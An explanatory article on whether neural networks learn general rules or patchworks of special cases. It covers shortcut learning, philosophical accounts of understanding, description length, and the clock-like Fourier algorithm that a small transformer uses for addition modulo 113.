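# When neural networks learn the underlying rule and when they learn a patchwork of special cases

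## How can a network give right answers without having found the rule?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following steps a programmer wrote. Its right answers can come from a general rule that holds across the whole subject, or from a patchwork of separate responses that each suit some of the training examples, with no principle connecting them. On questions similar to the training examples, it can be impossible to tell whether the network has learned the rule or a patchwork.

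The philosopher David Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, compares three students of arithmetic. The first prepares for a test by memorizing sums such as 7 + 5 = 12 and 13 + 9 = 22. She may well get a high mark, but knowing that 7 + 5 = 12 doesn't help her with 8 + 5. The second lines up the digits and carries, so she has less to remember and can add any pair of numbers. The third also knows why carrying works, because she can derive it from place value. If the test contains only sums that the first student memorized, all three give the same answers.

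A pocket calculator, like the student who carries digits, adds by a general procedure, but it contains no derivation of that procedure. So a network could find the rule for addition without representing why the rule works.

### Training and testing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a network as layers of small processing units that loosely resemble brain cells. Units in one layer pass numbers to units in the next, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. In a network for images, early layers might pick out edges, and deeper layers might combine the edges into faces. The network learns these features during training, without anyone programming them in.

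The weights, together with a few other adjustable numbers, are the network's parameters. A toy network has a few thousand of them and a large one has billions. Mathematically the whole thing is a function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$ into an output, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters at once. Training requires a list of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with their right answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ (the training data) and a measure of error, the loss:

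$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far one output is from the right answer. The training program computes the loss, determines whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would lower the loss, changes the parameters slightly in those directions, and repeats this many thousands of times.

A low loss on the training data is weak evidence that a network has learned anything general, since a network that merely memorized the data would reach it too. Researchers therefore test the network on examples held out of training. They usually choose these at random, so the held-out examples are the same kind of data as the training examples. But a network trained on X-rays from one group of hospitals may later be used on scans from another group, with different machines and patients. Such a change in the kind of data between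 training and later use is called a distribution shift, and success on held-out data doesn't guarantee that the network will still work well after one.

### A task with 12,769 questions

Much of the research uses a very small subject, modular addition, because real subjects are messy. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, called the modulus. A clock face uses modulus 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses modulus 113, as earlier experiments did. With that modulus, 110 + 5 gives 2, the remainder when 115 is divided by 113. Each input is a whole number from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions.

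A table with 12,769 entries can answer every question about adding two numbers modulo 113, and so can a one-line procedure. Because their answers always agree, no test drawn from these questions can tell them apart. But if the modulus changes to 127, the procedure needs only one edit, while about half of the table's entries become wrong.

A network doesn't get the full table, though. Freeborn trained one on a random 60 percent of the questions, roughly 7,660 of them, and held back the other 5,100 or so. A table made from the training questions alone has blanks for all of those, and a blind guess is right once in 113 tries. Nor do neighboring entries help much. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 110 lies next to 111, and questions with the same answer need not look alike: 110 + 5 and 1 + 1 both give 2. High accuracy on the held-out questions would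 therefore be strong evidence against a bare lookup table. (Freeborn's network did get there, long after it had fitted the training questions, a delay that researchers call grokking.)

### From outputs back to solutions

The general argument for caution about right answers has four steps.

1. Training changes the parameters so as to lower the loss, and the loss formula above contains the parameters only by way of the outputs.
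2. Different settings of the parameters, with different internal workings, can give the same outputs.
3. Such settings have exactly the same loss, so the loss cannot favor one of them over another.
4. A right output, or a long run of them, is therefore compatible with all of these settings and does not reveal which one training has reached.

Mathematics backs the second step. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied about the simplest network that has an inside at all. It multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to get hidden values, then multiplies those by a matrix $W_2$ to get the output. Now take any invertible matrix $Q$, and replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$. The two changes cancel:

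$$W_2 Q^{-1} Q W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x$$

The output stays the same for every input while the hidden values change. To show how little the outputs constrain the hidden values, Braun and colleagues picked a solution in which the hidden values for a set of items formed an elephant when plotted as points. The network still placed every item correctly in the hierarchy it had to learn.

That proves that a network's outputs don't determine its internals. It doesn't yet prove that a network will contain a patchwork, because swapping in $Q$ leaves the function as a whole unchanged. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a closer parallel to the table and the procedure. Its networks take a pixel's position and return its color, so running a network over all positions draws its complete behavior as one picture. Two networks drew the same skull.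 One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended search that evolves networks with no fixed target, and the other from ordinary training on the finished image. The researchers found that different parts of the evolved network handled largely separate features of the picture, while the trained network had split what should have been single concepts into disconnected pieces and tangled them together. When they varied individual weights, networks like the evolved one were far better at changing one underlying feature of the picture while preserving the rest. A single picture is a tiny domain, and Kumar and colleagues offer the result as a reason to worry about large models, without claiming to have measured the problem there.

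This argument shows that outputs don't determine which solution a network contains, but it doesn't show which solution is likely. Many training methods add a penalty on the size of the parameters, so two settings with identical outputs can still score differently. In the networks that Braun and colleagues analyzed, requiring the smallest possible weights removes most of the freedom in how items are represented, because the data then determine which items have similar hidden values.

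### Between the table and the rule

Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree, with memorization at one end and most real systems in the middle. Modular addition can illustrate each part of this range.

Memorization is the table: each training question has its own entry, and no entry helps with any other.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but fails when conditions change. Suppose someone sorted a file of addition questions by answer, numbered them in that order, and gave the network each question's number along with the question. The network could use the number to predict the answer, even for held-out questions from the same file, until someone renumbered them. It would need far less storage than a lookup table but would have learned nothing about addition.

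A network can also use heuristics, which are partial regularities that give or narrow down the answer for some range of inputs. "If the sum is below 113, leave it alone" is correct for 6,441 of the 12,769 questions, just over half. Another regularity is that order doesn't matter. A network that stored its training questions and also used this fact could answer 5 + 110 from its entry for 110 + 5. If it had stored 60 percent of the questions, its held-out accuracy would rise from under 1 percent to about 60 percent, though it still would not have the rule.

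At the top of the scale, the line between a patchwork and the rule is blurred. The heuristic for sums below 113 and a second one, "otherwise subtract 113", together cover every question. It would be odd to call the pair a patchwork, since both start from the same sum. Whether a solution is a patchwork therefore seems to depend on how its pieces are related as well as how many there are.

### The stars and the moons

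A well-known toy example of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), in which a small standard network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. On images where position no longer indicated the category, its accuracy fell to random guessing, because it had learned to use the objects' positions and ignore what they looked like.

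At least three rules fit the original images: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The ordinary held-out test could not distinguish these rules, because a random split leaves the same accidental link between position and label in both parts of the data. More held-out images of the same kind would not have helped. Images on which the rules disagree can distinguish them. Randomizing the size of the objects makes the pixel count unreliable, and moving them around does the same for the position rule. But someone has to think of a rival rule before they can build a test for it, and the possible cues in a photograph or a page of text are much harder to list.

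Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

The star-and-moon network's use of position was not a mistake under its training setup. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language article by three of the same researchers, points out that position and shape were both valid solutions, and that the setup gave no reason to expect a preference for shape. That preference came from the people who set the task. If every star that anyone would ever want to classify sat at the top right or bottom left, position would be a perfectly good rule. Whether a solution counts as a shortcut therefore depends on the domain it is supposed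 to cover, which somebody has to specify.

These examples date from 2020 or before. Networks have improved enormously since, but the gap between test results and wider competence has not closed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because they excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. It also warns that test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness in practice. Shortcuts are one of several possible explanations. Another is that real work involves unfamiliar interfaces and odd problems that the tests never included, which would cause problems even for a system that used no shortcuts.

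### Right answers and luck

Philosophers have worried for much longer about right answers from the wrong source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the example of William, who tosses a coin and, without any reason, feels sure it will land tails. It does land tails, but nearly everyone agrees that he did not know it would.

A shortcut can work thousands of times in a row, which makes it different from William's luck. It is closer to Barn County, a thought experiment that Alvin Goldman published in 1976. Henry drives through a county full of barn facades that look real from the road. By chance he looks at the only genuine barn and believes, correctly, that it is a barn. His eyesight is fine and his belief is reasonable, yet most philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, because he would have been fooled almost anywhere else along the road. The position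 rule for stars and moons has a similar weakness. It succeeds because the test images happen to share an arrangement with the training images, and that arrangement has nothing to do with whether a shape is a star.

Ruling out luck does not rule out the memorizing student, because it is no accident that she knows 7 + 5 = 12. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* uses a student who has memorized many facts from a textbook to show that someone can know a lot and understand very little. This is why Freeborn's account of understanding excludes both luck and rote memory. Excluding luck is the more contested of the two. Philosophers broadly accept it for knowledge, but some hold that understanding is compatible with certain kinds of luck.

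Freeborn takes the stricter view. He describes the modular-addition network, after its late improvement, as "correct for the right kind of reason" because its internal workings track a regularity of addition itself. The alternative, for him, is a patchwork of features specific to the training sample or setup, which help with prediction there but are not part of the rule.

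## When does a learned solution count as matching a rule?

To judge whether a network is right for the right reason, we need a way to tell right reasons from wrong ones. Freeborn proposes a definition of understanding that could apply to people, machines or whole organizations, so it doesn't mention consciousness or language. It treats understanding as a relation between an agent and one property of a target system, so a network can understand one thing about a subject and miss another. Freeborn offers the definition as a way to make disputes precise and doesn't claim that it captures everything people mean by "understanding".

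An agent "systematically understands" a property to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. **An adequate model.** Some part of the agent works as a model of the target. The model may simplify or distort, as long as it predicts the property well enough for the purpose at hand and does so because it tracks features of the target.
2. **Tracking without memorization.** The model follows the property by way of a regularity, not a store of examples.
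3. **Bridge principles.** Stable encodings and decodings connect the model's internal states to the target. Without them, an internal state is only a list of numbers.
4. **Derivation.** The agent itself can get from the model to claims about the property, at least approximately.

The last two conditions stop a network from getting credit for a person's work. Suppose a network outputs meaningless numbers, and a researcher who already knows the answers writes a codebook that translates each number into the correct sum. Because the codebook is doing the adding, Freeborn counts an encoding or decoding as part of the system only if the designers fix it before use, it runs automatically, and it is part of how the system normally gets from situations to answers. The same rule applies to a probe, a small extra model that researchers train afterwards to read information out of a network's internal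 states. A probe can show that the information is there, but the network may not use it.

### From a question to an answer

Freeborn describes the full route as a chain of four steps, each of which works on the result of the one before:

$$\text{answer} = \delta\big(g_\theta(r_\theta(\iota(\omega)))\big)$$

The formula works from the inside out, starting with $\omega$, a situation in the target system, such as the question 110 + 5 modulo 113. The encoding $\iota$ turns the two numbers into two symbols that the network can process. The first part of the network, $r_\theta$, turns those symbols into an internal state, a long list of numbers. The readout $g_\theta$ turns that state into 113 scores, one for each possible answer. Finally, the decoding rule $\delta$ reports the highest-scoring answer, which should be 2.

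Training adjusts only the two middle steps, those with a $\theta$, and the designers choose the outer two. Freeborn's "agent" is the entire chain, and the model that may or may not match the target lies in the internal states in the middle and the relations among them.

What would it take for them to match? For structural understanding, Freeborn requires a structure-preserving map between the relevant parts of the model and the target. Mathematicians call such a map a homomorphism. A simple one sends every whole number to "even" or "odd". Adding two numbers and then checking whether the result is even or odd gives the same answer as checking first and then combining (odd and odd make even, odd and even make odd):

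$$h(a + b) = h(a) \oplus h(b)$$

Here $h$ is the map and $\oplus$ is the rule for combining evens and odds. The map discards everything about a number except whether it is even or odd, but it preserves one relation exactly. A system that tracked only even and odd could determine that 3,817 + 2,406 is odd, but could not calculate the sum. Freeborn therefore ties understanding to a particular property and allows the match to be partial.

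Freeborn's example is a physics student who models a sample of decaying barium with the equation $dN/dt = -\lambda N$. The real nuclei decay one at a time and at random, while the model's curve is smooth. The model still preserves the relation that matters, because its rate of decay is proportional to the number of nuclei left. The student can use it to predict the count and also knows something about why the count falls as it does.

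Structural understanding may require nothing more. Freeborn distinguishes it from reductive understanding, in which the agent derives the property from something more fundamental, as Newton derived Kepler's ellipses from a law of force. Freeborn mentions but doesn't develop a third kind, causal understanding, which would require correct predictions about what happens when someone intervenes on the target.

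### Changing what should not matter

The second condition, tracking without memorization, needs a test. Freeborn's main one is a robustness test. Choose a family $\Pi$ of changes that alter a situation but leave alone whatever determines the property of interest. The system's predictions should then stay about the same:

$$\hat{p}(S, \omega) \approx \hat{p}(S, \pi(\omega)) \quad \text{for every } \omega \text{ in the domain and every } \pi \in \Pi$$

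In this formula, $S$ is the system, $\omega$ is a situation, $\pi(\omega)$ is the same situation after the change, and $\hat{p}$ is the system's prediction.

For modular addition, one suitable change is to raise the first number and lower the second by the same amount. So 110 + 5 becomes 111 + 4, then 112 + 3, then 0 + 2 (because 113 counts as 0), and the answer is 2 every time. Each answer has 113 such questions. A network that adds will give the same answer to all of them. A table built from a random 60 percent of the questions has entries for about 68 of them and blanks for the rest.

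Freeborn presents stability as a necessary condition for non-memorization, but it isn't sufficient. A network that answers 7 to every question is perfectly stable, so the predictions must also be correct. Stability and correctness together still aren't enough, because a complete table of all 12,769 answers has both. Distinguishing the table from the procedure requires comparing how much information each contains.

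### Counting the bits

Freeborn uses the Minimum Description Length framework, which treats learning as a way of stating data more briefly. Let $L(D)$ be the number of bits needed to list the data outright. A hypothesis $H$ compresses the data if

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D)$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and $L(D \mid H)$ is the number needed for whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained.

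In addition modulo 113, each answer is one of 113 possibilities, so recording it takes $\log_2 113 \approx 6.82$ bits. Listing all 12,769 answers in a standard order takes about 87,000 bits. The heuristic "if the sum is below 113, leave it alone" handles 6,441 questions, so only the other 6,328 answers need listing, which takes about 43,000 bits plus a little for the heuristic itself. The full procedure handles every question, so no answers need listing. In a common programming language it is `(a + b) % 113`, which takes 104 bits at eight bits for each of its 13 characters. Even with a few thousand more bits to define addition and remainders, it would be far shorter than the table.

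The difference in length between the table and the procedure widens as the modulus grows. With modulus 1,009, the table needs about 10 million bits, while the procedure needs one more character. Freeborn characterizes memorization this way, as a description that grows with the amount of data instead of with the complexity of the regularity.

Description length is harder to apply to an actual network. By Freeborn's dimensions, the modular-addition network has roughly 400,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, they would take up about 13 million bits, some 150 times as much as the table they are supposed to compress. Freeborn therefore refers to an "effective" description length, which requires a suitable measure, but doesn't settle on one. Any claim that a network has compressed its data depends on that choice. The idea is still meaningful, because many of those bits could change without affecting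 any answer. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, cite work by DeMoss and colleagues on measures of this kind, which typically fall when a network moves from memorizing to generalizing.

Compression isn't enough either, because shortcuts also compress. In the star-and-moon images, "top right or bottom left means star" replaces a list of labels with one short sentence. That sentence is probably shorter than any usable description of a star's shape, so a learner that selected only for the shortest description of its training data might well learn the position rule. Freeborn therefore asks for compression of regularities that survive the changes in $\Pi$. This excludes the position rule, which fails when the objects move, and the complete table, which would pass the robustness test but is too long.

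### A doughnut made of flat pieces

Many ordinary neural networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Layers of these units divide the input space into regions, and within region $k$ the network computes a linear formula, $A_k x + b_k$. The whole function is therefore literally a patchwork of flat pieces joined at their edges, which is a reason to doubt that such a network could mirror the structure of anything smooth or global.

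Freeborn tested whether such a function could capture a global property by training a network on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The target was a function $F$ that depends on a point's height $z$ and its distance $\rho$ from the doughnut's axis:

$$F = (\rho - 2)^2 + z^2 - 0.7^2$$

Here 2 is the distance from the axis to the middle of the tube, and 0.7 is the tube's radius. $F$ is negative inside the doughnut, positive outside and zero on the surface. The network had 4,481 parameters and was trained on the values of $F$ at 262,144 grid points. Each example gave the value at a single point, and none included explicit information about a hole. After training, Freeborn extracted the surface where the network's output was zero and found that its Euler characteristic (the number of corners minus edges plus faces) was $\chi = 0$. A closed, connected surface with an inside and an outside has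 $(2 - \chi)/2$ holes, so this surface had exactly one.

The experiment answers the worry about flat pieces, because together they form a surface with a hole even though no single piece has one. It is weaker evidence that the network found the rule for a torus. The grid points were about 0.11 apart and the tube was 1.4 thick, so storing the training values and interpolating between neighbors would also have produced one hole. The compression is more impressive, since the network used 4,481 numbers in place of 262,144.

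The result also concerns only one property. A true torus looks the same after any turn about its axis, and a surface with finitely many flat facets can't have that symmetry exactly. Freeborn similarly argues that a thousand flat facets could closely match a sphere and still encode nothing about its rotational symmetry.

It is also unclear whether the system itself derives the hole. In one footnote, Freeborn describes the software that extracts the surface as the investigator's tool, outside the agent, but in the next includes extraction and measurement in the agent's own procedure. On the first reading, the fourth condition fails because the network only gives values at points and a person finds the hole. On the second, hand-written software derives the topology from those values, which leaves open how much of the result is due to what the network learned.

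### Unified and "monstrous" theories

The four conditions don't require the model to be unified. A network that has learned many local regularities can meet them to some degree, which Freeborn calls fractured understanding. Freeborn treats unity as a further ideal, taken from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. On Kitcher's view, science advances understanding by deriving many phenomena from the same few patterns of reasoning, which leaves fewer facts to accept without explanation. For example, Newton's laws explain the motion of cannonballs, planets and tides.

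The philosopher of science Votsis considers a hypothesis unified when evidence for one part supports the other parts. Votsis calls a theory "monstrous" if it merely joins independent claims, each supported by its own piece of data.

Votsis's standard helps classify the awkward pair of heuristics for modular addition, "leave sums below 113 alone" and "otherwise subtract 113". Both start from the ordinary sum, so evidence that a network computes 50 + 40 properly is also some evidence that it will get 60 + 70 right. Two entries in a lookup table have no such connection. By this standard, the pair is one unified procedure with two cases, and the table is monstrous however accurate it is.

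Freeborn connects these ideas to a dispute about whether anyone can explain what neural networks do. In 2021 Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued that four standard philosophical accounts of explanation apply to networks of any complexity. Prasetya (2022) replied that they had overlooked Kitcher's account, on which complexity does matter. To explain an output, one would have to trace it through perhaps millions of parameter values, and the resulting derivation would apply to essentially one trained network. Prasetya concluded that networks are not explainable in Kitcher's sense. Erasmus and Brunet (2022) answered that an explanation that unifies less is still an explanation. They added that researchers' methods for analyzing networks are also unifying, since the same methods work on many networks.

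Freeborn thinks each side is partly right. A typical network doesn't contain a small stock of reusable principles, but some networks do find simple structures that cover their whole domain, and neither side says when to expect which. That seems fair, but it addresses a slightly different question. Prasetya and his critics were arguing about people's explanations of networks, while Freeborn is asking about a network's own model of its subject. These are different because a lookup table for addition has a very short explanation (it returns the stored entry) but contains no unified model of addition.

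### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz also treat understanding as a matter of seeing connections, but they sort it by what is being connected. They distinguish three tiers:

| Tier | What the network connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | Descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge |
| State-of-the-world | Concepts that go together in fact | Marie Curie and being a physicist |
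| Principled | Many facts that share a rule | The answers in modular addition |

The bridge example comes from Templeton and colleagues, who studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. They found a pattern of activity that responded to images of the bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. When they set this activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, so the pattern affected what the model wrote as well as responding to its input. The second tier can include facts that change as the model reads, such as the position in a board game.

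Freeborn's scale runs from memorization to a compact general model, whatever the subject. The tiers don't correspond to fixed positions on that scale. A language model could be excellent at connecting facts about Marie Curie without having a principle that unifies them, and this may not be a defect if no such principle exists.

The two accounts also differ on modular addition. Freeborn credits the network with structural understanding. Beckmann and Queloz go further and argue that its internal procedure meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding, partly because the procedure relies on true geometric facts. This seems too generous, because the network uses those facts without deriving them, much as a pocket calculator uses facts about carrying digits. Freeborn's more modest claim is easier to defend.

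Beckmann and Queloz are more cautious about large language models, which they describe as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, with good and bad ones working on the same question in parallel. In studies of syllogisms, for instance, researchers found a mechanism that follows an argument's logical form, but other mechanisms that respond to its content can override it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd. This matters for Freeborn's fourth condition because finding a general procedure somewhere inside a network doesn't establish that the procedure produced a particular answer.

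### Are matching structures too easy to find?

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for Bertrand Russell's view that we learn only about the structure of the world from science. Given enough objects, we can define relations among them that have any structure we like. For example, we can number 113 pebbles from 0 to 112 in any order and say that two pebbles "combine" into the pebble whose number is their sum modulo 113. The pebbles then have exactly the structure of modular addition, but nobody would say they understand it. A structure-preserving map is therefore too weak a test on its own, and Freeborn requires more than that.

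Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, cites Newman's paper as an early statement of this worry and agrees that correspondences are easy to find. Most philosophers who appeal to them therefore also require the system to use the correspondence in a way that explains its success. The standard example is a rat's place cells, brain cells that are each most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighboring places have strong connections, and some models of route planning propose that the rat uses these connections to find a short path. If the connections matched the layout of the maze less well, the rat would do worse. The pebbles don't meet this requirement, because nothing they do depends on how they are numbered. Freeborn's derivation condition also excludes them, because it requires the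 internal model to produce the answers.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that the problem comes back even when researchers test for use. The usual test compares a network with a proposed algorithm that has intermediate steps:

1. Choose a map that translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's steps.
2. Run the network on two inputs, and copy the part of the state that supposedly holds one step from the second run into the first.
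3. Check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. The assumptions include that no layer loses information about the input, that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps, and that the network solves the task.

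In their experiments, the last assumption turned out to be unnecessary. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The correct next word is "Juana". With a flexible enough map, the test gave a perfect score to language models whose weights were still random. Those models had not been trained, so they could not have learned who received the mango.

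This matters for Freeborn's definition. The bridge principles fix how questions enter the network and how answers leave it, but a researcher proposes the structure-preserving map between them afterwards. Allowing only simple, linear maps helps a good deal. In the mango task, linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained. But some networks may encode information in non-linear ways, and Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps.

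A better reply comes from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). It accepts that nearly every network implements nearly every algorithm in this minimal sense, and that such a map can explain one fixed behavior of one network at one time. But people almost always want to know what a network will do in cases they haven't yet seen. For this purpose, a map is a good explanation only if it helps predict those cases, and a contrived map is unlikely to. Sutter and colleagues found evidence for this when a map they had fitted using one set of names did badly on different names. So Freeborn's definition must also require that the map keep working on inputs that weren't used to find it.

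Successful prediction can be evidence that a network's internal states correspond to something real, but it doesn't by itself show that they correspond to a particular rule. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue from predictive success to real correspondence, using the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. According to this argument, a theory's accurate new predictions would be miraculous if the theory corresponded to nothing real. The star-and-moon network was very accurate on new images with the familiar arrangement because its internal states corresponded to position.

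### Plus and quus

Another objection draws on the philosopher Saul Kripke, who in 1982 imagined a person who has never added numbers as large as 57, and asked what makes it true that this person has been adding all along. Perhaps the person has been following "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every past answer fits both rules. Likewise, however many sums a network gets right, some other rule agrees with all of them but differs from addition on sums the network has not yet been given.

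Testing can settle the behavioral version of this problem for addition modulo 113, because there are only 12,769 possible questions. If a network answers all of them correctly, it can't be following a rule that differs from modular addition on any of them. Ordinary addition has infinitely many questions, so testing can never cover them all.

Looking inside the network helps, since a network that computed quus should contain something that reacts when a number reaches 57. But this works only if the researcher limits how internal states can be mapped to the rule. The result of Sutter and colleagues suggests that, without such limits, one could find quus in a network that adds.

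Description length offers another reply. The clause about 57 adds bits to the description and so far accounts for no data. A skeptic can rightly object that this depends on the language, since in a language where "quus" is a basic word, "plus" needs the extra clause. But translating between the two languages adds a fixed number of bits, no matter how much data there is. That can reverse the ranking of two rules that differ by a few dozen bits, though it can't make an 87,000-bit table shorter than a one-line procedure. Description length is therefore good at separating a rule from a patchwork and much worse at separating a rule from its closest variants.

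Kripke's deeper question was what makes it true that someone *means* addition, and no measurement of a network answers that. Researchers can get by without an answer if they treat "this network adds" as a prediction that they may have to withdraw. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a child who can judge whether two shapes match, whether two facial expressions match, and whether the two verdicts agree. If the child can also tell up from down but fails when arrows replace the faces, we should conclude that the child grasped sameness only within a limited range. Similarly, if a network adds correctly only up to 57, we should conclude that it learned addition only within that range.

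### Who decides what is irrelevant?

The robustness test requires someone to list the changes that shouldn't matter. Freeborn concedes in a footnote that the question of which changes preserve the relevant structure is "necessarily interest-relative". The examples given are a new background or different lighting for an image, and relabeled symbols for a task such as modular addition.

Whether a network counts as matching a rule can depend on whether its encoding is treated as part of the system. If someone swapped the symbols for 5 and 6 after training, addition would be unchanged, but a network that had been adding flawlessly would get most questions containing a 5 or a 6 wrong, because its parameters are tied to the old symbols. The test is unfair if the encoding is part of the system, since the swap has then broken the system, but if the encoding is incidental, the network has failed.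 Someone could defend almost any network by deciding afterward that every change that makes it fail is a relevant one.

The best reply is that choosing the standard is separate from meeting it. The choice depends on people's purposes, but once someone has named the property and the permitted changes, whether a network's predictions stay stable under those changes is a matter of fact. Fixing the list of changes before running the test guards against excuses. Freeborn already demands this of the bridge principles, which nobody may select afterwards "to rationalize success", and the same should apply to the list of changes. Freeborn also treats understanding as a matter of degree, so two people who disagree about relabeling can still agree that one network's predictions stay stable under a wider range of changes than another's.

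This reply works well for tasks like modular addition, where the mathematics determines exactly which changes to the two numbers leave the answer the same. Nobody has completely defined tasks like summarizing a text or recognizing a toxic comment, let alone listed everything that shouldn't affect the result. A claim that a network has found "the rule" for such a task is therefore less definite, however well the network performs.

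## What does a network compute once it has found the rule for modular addition?

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a very small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on addition modulo 113. They used 30 percent of the 12,769 possible questions for training. After about 10,000 passes through these questions, the network could also answer nearly all of the others. The researchers then examined its weights and internal states and found that it adds by rotation, much as the hand of a clock does.

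### Numbers as angles

On a twelve-hour clock, ten o'clock is 10/12 of a turn from the top. Adding five hours moves the hour hand to 15/12 of a turn, which is the same position as 3/12, or three o'clock, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started. Adding by rotation therefore needs no separate step to find the remainder.

The network does this with 113 positions instead of twelve, and on several circles at once. On a circle with frequency $k$, each number is $k/113$ of a full turn past the one before it. At frequency 14, the number 5 is 70/113 of a turn from the start. The number 110 is at 1,540/113, which is thirteen full turns and 71/113 of another. Dropping the full turns and adding the two angles gives 141/113, or one full turn and 28/113 of another. This is the same position as the number 2, which is the right answer to 110 + 5.

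The network carries out the computation in four steps. Write $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ for the angle between neighboring numbers at frequency $k$.

1. The network looks up $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$, the coordinates of the two numbers on the circle. It stores them in its embedding, a list of 128 values for each possible input.
2. The middle layers combine the two angles, $A = w_k a$ and $B = w_k b$, using identities from school trigonometry:

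$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\,\cos B - \sin A\,\sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\,\cos B + \cos A\,\sin B$$

3. For each candidate answer $c$ from 0 to 112, the output layer compares the combined angle with the angle of $c$:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

4. The output layer adds up these cosines over all the frequencies in use, and the candidate with the highest total is the answer:

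$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the weight that the network gives to frequency $k$.

For the right answer, $a+b-c$ is 0 or 113, so the cosine is 1 at every frequency. No other candidate reaches exactly 1 at any frequency, so a single frequency would be enough in principle. But some wrong answers come extremely close. At frequency 1, the wrong answers 1 and 3 to 110 + 5 both score $\cos(2\pi/113)$, about 0.998. Small errors elsewhere in the network could easily erase this difference of 0.0015.

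Choosing a different single frequency doesn't help, because it only changes which wrong answers come close. Eight steps at frequency 14 make 112/113 of a turn, so the near misses there are 10 and 107, the numbers eight away from 2. But near misses at one frequency are usually poor matches at another, so adding frequencies together separates the right answer from the rest. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, some of the candidates for 110 + 5 score as follows (rounded):

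| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 18 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

Of the 112 wrong answers, 18 and 99 tie for the highest score. The right answer now leads them by 2.41, more than 1,500 times its lead at a single frequency. Being off by only one doesn't help a wrong answer here, since 3 scores far lower than 18.

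### Does the network really do this?

Sutter and colleagues showed that researchers can use a flexible enough map to find almost any algorithm in almost any network. Nanda and colleagues' account is much less flexible because it allows only sines and cosines at a handful of frequencies. It also predicts what should happen when someone deletes them.

They began with the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and measures the strength of each. With modulus 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, but only six had any real strength in the embedding, and the later layers made significant use of only five of those. The scores for every candidate answer to every question form a table of 113 × 113 × 113 numbers, about 1.4 million. The formula in step 4, with five adjustable weights, accounted for 95 percent of the variation in that table.

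The remaining 5 percent seems to be noise, because replacing the network's scores with those from the formula lowered the loss on held-out questions from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The researchers also examined the 512 units of the main hidden layer. In 433 of them, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85 percent of the variation. Replacing those units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 percent and did not reduce accuracy. The researchers left the other 79 units, which fit less well, unchanged.

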